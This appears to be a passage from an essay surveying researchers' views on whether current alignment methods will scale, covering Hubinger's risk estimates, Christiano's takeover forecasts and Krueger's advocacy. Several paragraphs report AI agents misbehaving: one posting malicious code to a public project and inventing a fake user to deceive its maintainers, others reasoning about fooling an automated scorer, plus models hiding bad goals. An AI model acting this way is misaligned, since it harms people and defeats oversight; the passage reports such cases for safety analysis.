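Some researchers now think that current methods are enough. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a co-author of the *Catastrophic Goodhart* theorem about KL penalties, quit an AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Garriga-Alonso argues that progress has been smooth, so people can fail many times, learn from their mistakes and still be all right.

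Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned", but he thinks developers have so far met only the easy versions of the problem. People can still read what a model did and decide whether it was acceptable, so they can detect a fault, change the training and check again. They will lose this ability when models do things too complicated for people to understand.

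In early 2024, Hubinger had put numbers on three ways that training could give a model bad goals:

| Source of the bad goals | Chance of a catastrophic problem, early 2024 | View in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text alone | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a bad character the model learned from text | 10–15% | Seen in practice, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
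| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Still the most concerning, and hardly tested yet |

The highest estimate is for the kind of training that companies are moving towards. An AI that learns to run a business for profit is rewarded for acquiring resources and influence, so enough such training might produce the broad, hidden goals that Ngo and colleagues warned about. The good news about pretraining barely changes this estimate.

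Hubinger also argues that more capable models will be better at hiding bad behaviour. The misbehaving models of 2025 often wrote their plans in plain words, and some acted like the villains in stories about AI. A stronger model could instead imitate what it expects a real superintelligence to do. This is speculative, but it is a more specific reason for Yudkowsky's fear that fixes tested on weak systems will fail on strong ones.

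Hubinger's research priorities do not fall clearly on either side of the argument between Krueger and those who want near-certainty. He wants better ways to supervise reward training, but he also wants developers to be confident in a training procedure before they run it, because they may be unable to check the result. That confidence would come from deliberately creating flawed models and testing which procedures fix them, rather than from a proof.

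Other researchers who spoke to Transformer agree that the difficulty will come with superhuman models. Jan Leike, who led the 2018 agenda and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that basic methods of scalable oversight worked better than expected, but thinks that a lot will break once models are far beyond human ability. All three people work on alignment, and two work for a company that sells the models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among outsiders would be. The article also predates the Hugging Face break-in.

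### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a lecture series in Toronto on 9 November 2026 by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the definition of a takeover that followed: AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military.

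Shivaune Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, who hosts the lectures, regard RLHF as a temporary measure because it trains AI to get a high score rather than to help people. Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a UK government test that posted malicious code to a public software project. When the project's maintainers obstructed it, the agent created a false user to persuade them that the request was reasonable. This agent set out to deceive people, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had reasoned about fooling an automated scorer.

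A week later, speaking as a private citizen in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said the risk of a takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers did not slow down. By Patel's summary, Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AI systems will solve the problem while they are rapidly improving.

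This is less of a reversal than it may seem, because in 2023 Christiano already expected plain RLHF to fail at some level of ability, though he was unsure how far above human level that would be. His view has changed more on how soon such systems might arrive. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that Christiano cited the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

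Christiano now wants companies to stop improving their algorithms for pretraining and reinforcement learning until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which might take six to twelve months. Otherwise, a company that later slowed down for safety could lose its lead to whoever had stolen its methods. Within research on reward training, the proposal distinguishes more efficient learning algorithms, which make stolen methods more valuable, from better graders, which mainly change what a model learns to do. Christiano admits that few people share his view.

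Even a very well-informed forecaster has no record of predicting takeovers. The coming year will hardly test the estimate, because a year without a takeover is 90% likely under a forecast of 10% and 99% likely under a forecast of 1%. Christiano's reasons for expecting the present methods to stop working deserve more weight than the estimate.

### Krueger after 2019

Krueger followed the 2019 advice for some years, studying when rewards are hackable and working on panels of reward models. Krueger now leads Evitable, and in an appeal for donations describes its mission as informing and organising the public and ending the "reckless race to develop superintelligence". Krueger hopes that in ten years people will look back on this race much as they now look back on slavery.

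The appeal makes no recommendation about technical research, so it does not repeat or withdraw the remark about unsafe-looking approaches. Krueger still thinks experiments on current systems can be informative. When another researcher wrote that some evidence of misbehaviour had little relevance to takeover risk because the models were still weak, Krueger objected that it was relevant anyway.
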